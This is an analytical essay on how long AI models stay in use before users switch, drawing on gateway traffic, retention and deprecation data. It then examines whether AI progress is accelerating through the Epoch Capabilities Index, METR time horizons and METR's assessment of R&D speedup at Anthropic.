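The investor Tunguz (2026) calculates that the average frontier model stays ahead for only 41 days. But losing the lead may make little difference to users, because the leads are often small. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, Anthropic had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and OpenAI had 1,481, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 22-point lead means voters would prefer the higher-rated model's answer only about 53% of the time.

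A model stops being worth its price when another does the same work for less. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a 2026 newsletter, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched its Claude Fable 5 on many tasks and cost half as much to run. Customers then had little reason to pay for Fable 5 for those tasks, but those with harder problems could still have good reason to.

People may stop using a model before it reaches that point because they want to try something new, or keep using it long afterwards because they are used to it. A model's working life ends when most of its users have left.

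A PC keeps working after its maker stops supporting it, but nobody can use most AI models once their makers switch them off. These closed models run only on computers that the maker controls or licenses. Open-weight models are an exception, since anyone who has the files can keep running them.

### How improvement and switching set working life

Suppose that quality per dollar grows at a constant rate of g log points a year, and that a user switches when a new model is R times as good for the money. R is the user's replacement threshold. After t years, the newest model is e^(gt) times as good per dollar as the old one. The user therefore switches at the time T when e^(gT) = R, which gives a working life of

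T = ln(R) / g

When a business replaced a four-year-old desktop PC in 1999, a PC of the same quality cost about 90% less than in 1995, so the new one offered about 10 times as much for the money. With that tenfold threshold for replacement, a system lasts 6.8 years if growth is 40% a year. At Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold growth a year for AI, it lasts about 11 months.

| Growth in quality per dollar | R = 1.25 | R = 2 | R = 10 |
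|---|---|---|---|
| 40% a year (0.34 log points) | 8 months | 2.1 years | 6.8 years |
| Doubling every year (0.69) | 4 months | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 13-fold a year (2.56) | 1 month | 3 months | 11 months |

If the 13-fold estimate is right, the formula predicts that someone as patient as a PC owner would replace an AI model after about a year, which fits the common remark that a model is obsolete by then. If AI instead improves by 0.51 log points a year, according to Zhu's hedonic index, the same person would keep a model for four and a half years.

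A technology that improves slowly can have a shorter working life than one that improves quickly, if people replace it for smaller gains. A technology that improves by 40% a year lasts eight months if people switch for a 25% gain. One that improves 13-fold a year lasts 11 months if they wait for a tenfold gain.

A single short working life is not evidence that progress is accelerating. If the growth rate (g) and the improvement that makes a user switch (R) stay the same, so does the working life (T). At a steady growth of 13-fold a year, a user who switches for a 10-fold improvement keeps each model for about 11 months. Only a series of progressively shorter lives would suggest acceleration, and a fall in R would also shorten them. If people who used to wait for a doubling start to switch for a 40% gain, working lives roughly halve, just as they would if g had doubled.

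Real models don't improve smoothly, so these figures are only a guide. In a post about which models people use, Tunguz found that large gains in the best score on one widely used index came roughly every three and a half months. Users can't switch to a better model until one is released, so many will leave at about the same time, soon after a big release. Users also have different thresholds for switching, so a model can keep some of them long after most have left.

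### What it costs to switch

The threshold depends largely on the cost of switching. Suppose a company spends S dollars a year on a model, switching would cost it K dollars, and it looks H years ahead. A new model that is R times as good per dollar does the same work for S/R, so the company breaks even when

H · S · (1 − 1/R) = K

If it spends $10,000 a year and looks one year ahead, the threshold is 1.25 for a switching cost of $2,000, 2 for $5,000, and 10 for $9,000. The rule leaves out the option of waiting for a still better model. Accounting for that option would raise the threshold when models improve quickly.

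Replacing a computer means buying a new machine, but a software developer can change AI models by editing a name in a program. On Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that connects software to many models, this is a one-line change. Checking that everything still works usually takes more work, since a new model may respond incorrectly to instructions that suited the old one or produce answers in a form that other software cannot handle.

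The time lost to a model change varies a great deal even for one person. In *I Ship Slower Than the Models Change*, a developer's account of his own projects, Bartak (2026) reports that he lost a month to a version change he chose to make, but only a day when a government ban took away his model overnight. For a full quarter, he had to make a new decision about models more often than every three weeks.

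Some users switch models without deciding to. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) explains that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let developers call a model by a "pinned" name, which keeps them on one version, or by an alias, which the company can point to a newer one. Developers who use an alias and people who use a chatbot's default model have no replacement threshold, because the company decides when their old model's working life ends.

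### How quickly traffic moves to new models

Vercel's customers move to new models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that AI models on Vercel's gateway had a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic went to models less than two months old. According to Vercel, 81% of tokens in July went to models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier.

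Customers moved to newer models even when they did not have to. In Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which covers the seven months to April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the Sonnet family's traffic by its first full month after launch, although the older versions remained available.

More than 200,000 teams used the gateway over those months, but they are not typical AI users, because they build software and chose a service that makes switching models easy. The largest teams, which made over ten million requests a month, each regularly used 35 models on average. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cautions against treating this one gateway's figures as market shares. The figures also cannot show how long a model stays in use among people who type questions into ChatGPT.

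The growth of AI use also makes old models seem to lose users faster than they do. Suppose that nobody ever leaves a model, but that all additional traffic goes to newly released ones. If total traffic grows by r log points a year, then

share of traffic on models younger than a years = 1 − e^(−r·a)

When traffic doubles, half of it can be on models released since the doubling began, even if no customer gives up an old one. Vercel's token volume doubled between May and July 2026. If it was still growing that fast in the autumn, growth alone could have put about half of its traffic on models less than two months old.

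OpenRouter, a similar service, has grown even more over a full year. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the service processed 182 trillion tokens in one week in November, about 39 times as many as in the same week of 2025. Under the formula, that growth rate would put 84% of traffic on models less than six months old, slightly more than the 81% Vercel measured on its own gateway.

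The launch of Kimi K3 followed this pattern closely. The Chinese company Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, and by the last week of the month it was processing 82% of the Kimi family's tokens. Yet the volume of the older Kimi models fell only slightly, and Vercel concluded that the demand was new.

Growth explains only part of this, because many customers also changed models. Among teams that used more than ten million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter.

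Total traffic on a model also cannot show how long its users stay, because it can hold steady while the customers change. US government export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its release. When the model returned on 1 July, its daily volume went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it that month had never used it before, perhaps partly because most teams had no time to try it in June.

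### New models that are not the best

A model can be new and popular without being close to the best. Tunguz found that 16% of tokens on OpenRouter went to state-of-the-art models, which he defined as those scoring within 10% of that week's best model on a benchmark index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That share fell slightly, from 17.5% in the first thirteen weeks of his data to 14.6% in the last thirteen.

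His figures cover 30 weeks, from November 2025 to May 2026, and only the most popular models that OpenRouter lists by name. They leave out everything people send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where the best closed models probably have a larger share. The 84% is therefore likely too high for AI use as a whole.

Price is the main reason for the low share. In one week of August 2026, six models processed about 80% of the tokens in Tunguz's data. On average they scored 77% as high as the best model and cost $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5. Few customers would pay 40 times as much for a higher-scoring model to sort emails or summarise web pages.

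The Chinese company DeepSeek has gained the most from this. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index June 2026* (2026) shows that DeepSeek had less than 1% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in April 2026, but the launch of its V4 models made it the third-largest provider in May. By July, its cheapest model, V4 Flash, was processing nearly a fifth of all tokens, more than any other model, at about a sixteenth of the average price. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* ranked a later DeepSeek Flash model first, with six times as many tokens as the version in second place.

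Customers also replace these models quickly, but with other cheap ones. Tunguz counts about 20 new models a month from the major AI companies, and only a few of them can set a record. The rest have to attract users by being cheaper, faster or better at one kind of work. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that the share of teams using a specialised model from TypeSafe AI on its first day was more than double the first-day share for any other recent model. Many developers test a new model when it comes out, so early use is partly curiosity.

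In late November 2026, open-weight models processed 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter, but closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports a similar gap on Vercel's gateway in August, when open-weight models had 56% of the tokens and 14% of the estimated spending.

Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people have switched models. In November, accounts that behave like AI agents (programs that call a model many times to finish a task) accounted for 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter but only 21% of the requests. In October, an agent's average request contained 86,200 tokens and a person's about 3,500. One company that changes the model behind its agents can therefore shift more tokens than thousands of people who switch chat models.

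### How long users stay

Studies that follow individual users avoid most of these problems. In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in it, published a study of OpenRouter's data. Aubakirova and Midha (2025) report in *State of AI* that the study covers more than 100 trillion tokens, on a service with over five million developers. OpenRouter was then handling over a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's service for developers averaged 8.6 trillion.

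For each model, the researchers grouped users by the month in which they first tried it and counted how many were still active later. About 35% of those who started using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active five months later. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May were still active after four months. People who started in the autumn left both models much faster. Other models, such as Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash, failed to retain any group.

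Aubakirova (2025) argues in *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* that a new frontier model attracts some users whose problem no earlier model could solve. They build their software around it, which makes switching difficult. These users have a high R in the formula. People who arrive later are more likely to be trying out several models that would all meet their needs. But developers who sign up in the first month may also be more committed than those who come later, and the retention figures are consistent with both explanations.

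Even these unusually loyal groups lost most of their members within five months. If users had left at a constant rate, half would have gone after about three months. Many probably left after a single trial, which would make the typical stay even shorter.

Tunguz compares this with business software, which he assumes keeps about 90% of its customers after five months, and with Facebook and Instagram, at about 80%. The comparison makes AI look less stable than it is. Someone who moves from one version of Claude to the next counts as lost to the old model, whereas a software company would count a customer who installs an update as retained. A developer who leaves OpenRouter to buy the same model directly from Google also counts as lost.

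### When makers withdraw their models

Anthropic publishes the dates when it withdraws models from its developer service, and gives customers at least 60 days' notice. The table shows the main models it released up to February 2025, each of which was its most capable when released.

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | November 2024 | 20 months |
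| Claude 2 | July 2023 | July 2025 | 24 months |
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | July 2025 | 20 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |

All of these models were available for far longer than the few months that most OpenRouter users kept using one. A company may withdraw a model that some customers still want, because it must keep chips ready to run the model however few people use it. Price can matter too. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $75 per million tokens of input, and withdrew it from its developer service less than five months later. By then OpenAI was selling GPT-4.1, which it described as similar or better in many respects, at $2 for the same amount.

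Users do not always prefer the newer model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, then 15 months old, from ChatGPT without warning. Many people protested, some because they preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner and others because they had come to treat it as a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and some users protested again. The company said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could have been several hundred thousand people. For them, the new models had not improved on what they cared about, so their g was zero or negative and they would have kept GPT-4o indefinitely if they could.

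Companies that host open-weight models withdraw them as well, sometimes at short notice. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* gives customers 14 days' notice. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations* (2026) lists models for withdrawal that range in age from 14 months, for a version of Google's Gemma 3, to almost three years, for Meta's Llama 2. Customers who depend on a withdrawn model can move to another host or run it themselves.

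### How soon free models catch up

Open-weight models also limit how long a closed model is worth its price. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the most capable models overall by an average of about three months.

Epoch AI found that models able to run on a home computer lag behind the best models by up to a year on several measures, including GPQA and Arena's ratings. The public therefore seldom loses a model's abilities for long when a company withdraws it.

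It is less clear whether open-weight models are catching up faster. In Tunguz's data, the best open-weight model averaged 48% of the top score in the thirteen weeks from November 2025 and 71% in the thirteen weeks to the end of May. But he looked only at popular models on OpenRouter, so part of the rise could have come from users discovering better open-weight models that already existed. Stanford HAI found that the leading closed model's lead over the leading open-weight one had narrowed to 0.5% by August 2024 but widened to 3.3% by March 2026, which does not suggest a steady trend.

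### How to test for a trend

A researcher could test whether working lives are getting shorter by grouping models by release date and measuring how long each took to lose most of its users. The study should count users instead of tokens, so that growth in traffic does not make old models look abandoned. It should also follow the same customers throughout, because a gateway's new customers may switch more readily than its old ones.

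The researcher also has to allow for models that people are still using. Suppose companies release ten models in January 2024 and ten more in January 2026, and in each group five stay in use for six months and five for two years. By December 2026, all of the first ten have gone out of use, after an average of 15 months. In the newer group, only the five short-lived models have gone out of use, after six months. A researcher who averages only the models no longer in use will conclude that working lives have fallen from 15 months to six, although they are the same in both groups.

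The standard correction is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) · (1 − d₂/n₂) · … up to month t

S(t) is the share of models that last longer than t months, d is the number whose lives end in a given month, and n is the number still in use just before that. Models still in use count in n for as long as the researcher has followed them. In the example, the formula gives the correct estimate that half of the models in each group last longer than six months.

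The table of Anthropic's models avoids the problem more simply, because it stops at February 2025 and the company has since withdrawn every model in it. The first four were available for 20 to 24 months and the last two for 16 and 12, so there is some sign that working lives are getting shorter. But these are six models from one company, and the dates reflect its decisions as well as its users'. Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model that Anthropic released on the same day as Claude 3 Opus, lasted only 16 months, so the working lives of these two differed by about as much as those of the early and late models in the table.

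Evidence from traffic is even more limited. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 took 76% of its model family's tokens within about two weeks of its release. The fastest earlier case in Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a similar share only in its second month. But GLM 5.2's daily volume grew about fiftyfold over those two weeks, so its high share may reflect new demand more than a faster move away from older models. Tunguz found no upward trend in the number of new models from major companies after November 2025.

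Before treating even a clear trend towards shorter working lives as evidence of acceleration, a researcher would have to measure how much better for the money each new model was when people switched to it. If that gain stayed the same while working lives shortened, the improvement rate must have risen, but if the gain shrank too, easier switching could be the whole explanation. After six weeks, a new model would be about 34% better for the money at Epoch AI's rate and 6% better at Zhu's, and either gain could be enough for someone who can switch by changing one line of code.

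## Whether the pace of AI progress is increasing

Shorter working lives would be only indirect evidence of acceleration. A more direct approach is to track what AI models can do over several years and check whether the rate of improvement has risen. This is difficult because no benchmark stays useful for long and the answer can depend on the scale researchers choose.

### How steady progress can look like acceleration

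Benchmark scores are uninformative near 100%, where they flatten, and at the bottom, where a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that models now pass through the range in between so quickly that a single benchmark cannot show a long trend. Researchers then write a harder benchmark and begin a new series of scores.

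In an invented example, the best model's ability rises by exactly 1.1 units every year on the kind of scale Zhu used to combine benchmark scores. On that scale, an old test has a difficulty of 0 and a new one has a difficulty of 4.4.

| Year | Ability | Score on old test | Score on new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 75% | 4% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 96% | 25% |
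| 4 | 4.4 | 99% | 50% |

Ability rises at a constant rate, but someone who follows the old test will think that progress is stalling, because the yearly gain shrinks from 25 percentage points to about 2. Someone who follows the new test will think that progress is accelerating, because the yearly gain grows from about 2 points to 25.

Putting both tests on one scale removes this illusion, but the result still depends on the scale. As with Zhu's index, two scales can rank models identically but space them differently. Researchers have to decide what counts as an equal step, and a different decision can make progress in the same record appear to speed up or slow down.

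### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It works much like Zhu's scale, but it also accounts for how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

Researchers can put benchmarks on the same scale by using models that were tested on more than one of them. In the example above, the model from year 2 scores 90% on the old test and 10% on the new one. This puts its ability 2.2 units above the old test's difficulty and 2.2 units below the new test's, so the new test is 4.4 units harder. Researchers can then work out that the models from years 0 and 4 are 4.4 units apart, even if the year 0 model was given only the old test and the year 4 model only the new one. The original index combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in this way.

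Among models that set new records, capability rose by about 0.6 units a year on average, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues tested how soon the index would reveal an acceleration by simulating benchmark data in which the pace of progress doubled on a particular date. Their method reliably detected the change within two to three months. Real data are harder to interpret because progress may speed up gradually, and companies can train models to do well on particular benchmarks without making them better at other things. The simulation also avoids the question of whether each point on the scale represents the same amount of progress, because the researchers decide in advance what a doubling means.

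### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, uses human working time as its scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. In a simple form, the curve is

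P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which it succeeds half the time), and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 30 minutes, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% is an average, and success varies by task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code would often be quicker.

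The table combines values from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January, with a later value from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
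| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 got halfway there within weeks, but the uncertainty interval for its horizon is very wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for it to fail. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

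### Whether time horizons are growing faster

The trend depends on which years and which tasks METR includes.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 older tasks | Doubling time, 228 newer tasks | Yearly growth, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Progress appears to have sped up on both sets of tasks. Since 2024 the time horizon has doubled about twice as often as over the whole period. But changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mostly because the estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for newer models rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different trend. The times for the longest tasks are also rough, because people had completed only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and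 METR estimated the rest.

A tenfold rise in time horizon can also be easier at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. It is therefore much easier for a model to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours.

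Recent progress probably sped up when measured by the difficulty of the tasks models can complete, although it slowed when measured by how long those tasks take people. The best horizon in the table rose 12-fold, from 5 minutes to an hour, in the nine months between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only about fivefold in the next nine months, up to Opus 4.5. The first rise was mostly within the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult, while the second was entirely above it.

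In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. METR's figure of 89 days for the period since 2024 is much shorter than his estimate for either year. Models released since his estimate also suggest a faster pace, but only weakly. If horizons had doubled every 135 days after GPT-5, a model released at the same time as Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about nine hours, compared with about six and a half hours at the historical rate of 210 days. Both figures are within the interval for Opus 4.6, so we can't tell from that model alone whether the pace increased.

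Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but if it affected every task equally, it would move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An uneven error could affect the trend more. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the horizons would be growing faster than measured.

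METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that models' abilities in AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks where success depended on judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

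Companies can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Faster progress on these tasks may therefore partly reflect where companies have concentrated their training.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Public models cannot show everything happening inside AI companies, which may use a new model for months before releasing it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, but did not try the unreleased models.

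METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR's main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The researchers compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024. They dated each unreleased model by when most employees could first use it.

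| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval around the main estimate covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range, from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly triple the pace), comes from changing the assumption about how difficult the tasks are. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues' simulation needed only two or three months to detect a doubling, but after a year of real data the answer still depends heavily on how task difficulty is scaled.

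The estimate of 1.4 for all developers matters more for AI as a whole, because one company can speed up by catching up with others, or after an unusually slow period, without any change in the pace of the field. METR suggests the gap could also exist because Anthropic's older scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Anthropic may instead have made one large advance and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this was a reasonable reading of the public models' scores, which jumped when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. The newer internal models make it much less likely, because their scores continue along the steeper line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on METR's chart, combines the two explanations and finds that a jump with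 Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but thinks other factors had a large influence in late 2025. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but AI now lets them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

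In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR's earlier trial with software developers showed that people can misjudge how much AI helps them.

Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details could help other companies go faster.

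The result still surprised some people who follow AI closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's finding is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on tasks with clear answers, but the public evidence does not show that the pace has doubled.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automation of research must also be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

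Cotra argues that the pace of AI progress has already increased. METR found that progress was about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The two measures do not match exactly. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, while the threshold covers overall capabilities. METR also compared the new pace with an average over 19 months, and the fastest sustained rate may have been higher than that average. Both differences make the threshold harder to reach. But Anthropic can meet the threshold if it expects a doubling, even if it has not observed one.

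Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra's conclusion is plausible, but the estimates are too close to two and too uncertain to confirm it.

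She also argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive.

The first is that capabilities grow through both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. When algorithms account for a share s of normal growth, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

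1 + 1/s

This is 3 if s is a half and 2.5 if s is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers need chips for experiments as well as time to work. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. With the same number of chips, progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

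Finally, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that AI currently increases effective labour around tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold figure from the staff polls, but the agreement is weak support because the polls are unreliable and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. For example, if labour mattered twice as much as compute, the second step would require only about 3 to 5 times as much labour.

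### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Some critics think that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with the lengths of real tasks that AI completes inside two companies. The real task lengths come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) and Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's.

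He also estimates that by September the best models had an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

METR warns against reading its time horizons as the length of any job AI can do. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while real work depends on other people and on knowledge of the project. METR has found that AI agents do much worse when people judge the whole result, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. A large gap is therefore unsurprising, and Naam's figures suggest how large it may be.

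The trend could still hold even if horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's. If they were always a thirty-third as long, they would double just as often, and at one doubling every four months they would be about 20 months behind the benchmark. Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for the pace of progress. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but continued slow growth would be strong evidence that faster progress on benchmarks does not carry over to real research.

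In an addendum, Naam discusses three objections from critics: ECI may not be the best measure to extrapolate from, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies, and some of the real tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could explain a good deal at an 80% success rate. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. In the formula for time horizons, with β at 1, that cuts the measured 80% horizon to a quarter of its length. Impossible tasks would explain a factor of 33 only if they made up close to 20% of the total.

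The choice of success rate also helps reconcile Naam's figures with more impressive ones. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can complete some tasks of that length and still fail at more than a fifth of much shorter ones. OpenAI also reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to rise less than these measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

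### How often earlier technologies broke their trends

History gives some idea of how unusual a sudden change would be. AI Impacts searched past technologies for discontinuities, meaning advances that took a technology far above its earlier trend in one step. Its researchers measured the size of each in years:

size = (new value − value the old trend predicted) / yearly progress on the old trend

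The researchers measured each discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a new invention took it 12 units above the trend, the discontinuity was worth 12 years. They found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, which cut the time to send a message from more than a week by ship to less than a day, and the atomic bomb, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. The count of ten probably makes discontinuities look more common than they were, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have had one.

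The change at Anthropic is very small compared with the ten largest discontinuities. A year of progress at twice the old pace puts a company one year ahead of its earlier trend. At that pace, it would take a century to get as far ahead as those discontinuities did in a single step.

In Nordhaus's data, the rate of improvement in computing more than tripled after 1985, and the faster pace lasted about two decades. A doubling in the pace of AI progress that lasted twenty years would therefore have a precedent. But such changes did not ruin Farmer and Lafond's forecasts, so strong claims of acceleration need good evidence.

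### What would show that an acceleration will last

The simplest test is to keep measuring. On METR's chart, as dprkay describes it, the recent trend is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the faster pace lasts, Anthropic's best score should rise by about 29 points by autumn 2027. If the company returns to its old pace, the score should rise by about 15. Researchers should choose the scale and benchmarks in advance, since they could otherwise pick whichever analysis gives the answer they expect.

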